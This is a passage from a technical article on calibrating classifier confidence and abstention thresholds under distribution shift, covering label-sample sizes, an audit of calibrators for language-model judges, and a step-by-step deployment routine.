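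Newer estimators have not removed the problem. *ALSA* (2025) uses the full set of logits. One version did better than thresholded confidence on CIFAR-10.2, a newly collected test set (an error of 0.6 points versus 4.6), but worse on corrupted CIFAR-10 images (5.1 versus 2.3). *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) adds predictions from a separate foundation model, because a classifier's own outputs can become biased under shift. According to *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026), most research on such estimates makes strong assumptions about the source of the shift, even though changes in population and data quality can occur together.

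These estimates also describe accuracy on all inputs, but the accuracy promised for an abstaining system applies only to the inputs it answers. A method can estimate average accuracy correctly and still misjudge accuracy on the answered inputs.

### How many labels are enough?

To estimate an accuracy a to within d at 95% confidence, a developer needs about

n = 1.96² a(1 − a)/d²

randomly chosen labels. At an accuracy of 0.7, that means 323 labels for a margin of 5 points, 81 for 10 points and 2,017 for 2 points.

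Showing that a system's error rate exceeds the promised 5% can take far fewer labels. If the developer labels 50 of the target answers in the example, about 9 will be wrong, compared with 2 at the original error rate. Nine errors in 50 give a 95% interval of roughly 9% to 31%, which excludes 5%.

Proving that the system stays within its error limit is much harder. If the true error rate is 4%, showing with 95% confidence that it is below 5% takes about 1,000 labelled answers. Even a 10% limit takes at least 29 labelled answers, all of them correct. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) accordingly found that 25 target labels could never certify a 10% limit. It also found that when thresholds were moved between two collections of open-ended questions, no strategy could certify any answers with any number of target labels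 tested.

Refitting a temperature needs fewer labels because it involves only one number. In Afrin and Shihab's tests, 16 target labels were usually enough to improve on the raw probabilities, but a fit to so few labels is still imprecise. In the earlier two-class example with a target accuracy of 0.66, the new confidence would have a standard error of 12 points with 16 labels and 5 points with 100. The source temperature left a gap of 19 points, so even 16 labels would usually help.

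Very small samples are riskier when the classifier is accurate. At 90% accuracy, there is a 19% chance that the classifier makes no mistakes on a sample of 16 labelled examples. The fitted temperature would then push every confidence towards 1. With 50 examples the chance is about 0.5%. About 100 is a reasonable starting point, with more if the classifier makes few mistakes.

### An audit of language-model judges

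Afrin and Shihab's 2026 audit shows how hard it is to check whether a calibrator will transfer. They used 13 language models as judges. Each judge read a question, a reference answer and another model's answer, then wrote a probability between 0 and 1 that the other model's answer was correct. The researchers fitted calibrators on one kind of task and tested them on another, in 1,176 transfers.

The table covers the main 448 transfers. The judges' raw probabilities had an average Brier score of 0.414.

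| Calibrator | Change in Brier score | Transfers made worse |
|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling, source task | −0.052 | 34% |
| Temperature, source task | −0.147 | 13% |
| Temperature, all tasks except the target | −0.163 | 17% |
| Platt scaling, 16 target labels | −0.136 | 12% |
| Temperature, 16 target labels | −0.171 | 9% |

The best method in the table reached a Brier score of 0.243, only slightly better than the 0.25 a judge would get by always answering 50%. Much of the improvement may therefore come from pulling extreme probabilities towards 50%. Sixteen labels were enough to correct severe overconfidence, but the audit does not show that the corrected probabilities were informative.

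The difference in accuracy between two tasks was a poor warning sign. Its correlation with the effect of Platt scaling was 0.25 in the main test and fell to 0.09 when a different model wrote the answers. Using the same labels to calculate the difference and to evaluate the calibrator would have inflated the main test's correlation to 0.44. The raw probabilities' Brier score on the 16 target labels predicted the calibrated score more consistently.

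They also derived a formal test that rejects a calibrator if its calibration error on the target must exceed a chosen limit. At a limit of 0.10, the test detected none of the harmful calibrators with 128 labels and 13% with 1,024. The formula subtracts six allowances for sampling error from the measured difference. Even with about 1,266 labels per task, each allowance is 0.05, so together they subtract 0.30. Passing the test is therefore no evidence that a calibrator is safe.

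Calibrators fitted on source data can become more harmful as judges improve. Four newer judges had better raw probabilities, with an average Brier score of 0.299, and source-fitted Platt scaling made 55% of their transfers worse. It raised the Brier score of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a frontier model, by 0.052, while Platt scaling fitted on 16 target labels lowered it by the same amount. This last comparison is only suggestive because it involved a single judge.

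Platt scaling fitted on the other tasks improved the probabilities but led to worse decisions. With the threshold fixed at 0.5, coverage fell from 74% to 37% and the average cost of decisions rose from 0.507 to 0.728. Developers who change the calibrator should therefore recheck the threshold.

### A routine for deployment

1. **Set the limits in advance.** Choose the highest acceptable error rate among answers, the largest acceptable signed gap and the lowest useful coverage. For the example, these could be 5%, 0.05 and 40%.

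2. **Look for a shift.** Track coverage, mean confidence and the frequency of each predicted class. In the example, coverage fell by 15 points, about seven standard errors with 1,000 inputs in each group. But a change in the correct labels may leave all these numbers the same. Even with labelled checks, the monitor in *Available Guardrails* had only an 11.3% chance of detecting a 2.5% change of this kind within 2,000 checks. The developer should therefore label some inputs regularly, even without an alarm.

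3. **Label a random sample.** Most labels should come from answered inputs, since the promise applies to them. A smaller sample of the other inputs shows whether the system is abstaining unnecessarily. If class frequencies may have changed, thresholds tuned for each class need checking too, because *A General Framework for Abstention Under Label Shift* (2018) notes that they cannot be expected to carry over.

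4. **Compare the results with the limits.** Suppose 100 labelled answers have a mean confidence of 0.97 and an accuracy of 0.82. The signed gap is 0.15, with a 95% interval of about 0.07 to 0.23, so it is above the limit of 0.05. If the interval included the limit, the developer would need more labels.

5. **Refit, raise the threshold or withdraw the model.** If the gap is too large, refit the temperature on target labels and apply the threshold to the new confidences. If the error rate among answers is still too high, raise the threshold. Check the final error rate and coverage on labels not used for either step. If no threshold satisfies both limits, withdraw the model until retraining or a better confidence score changes the trade-off. In the example, a threshold of 0.99 gives an acceptable error rate but a coverage of only 25%, so the developer should withdraw it.
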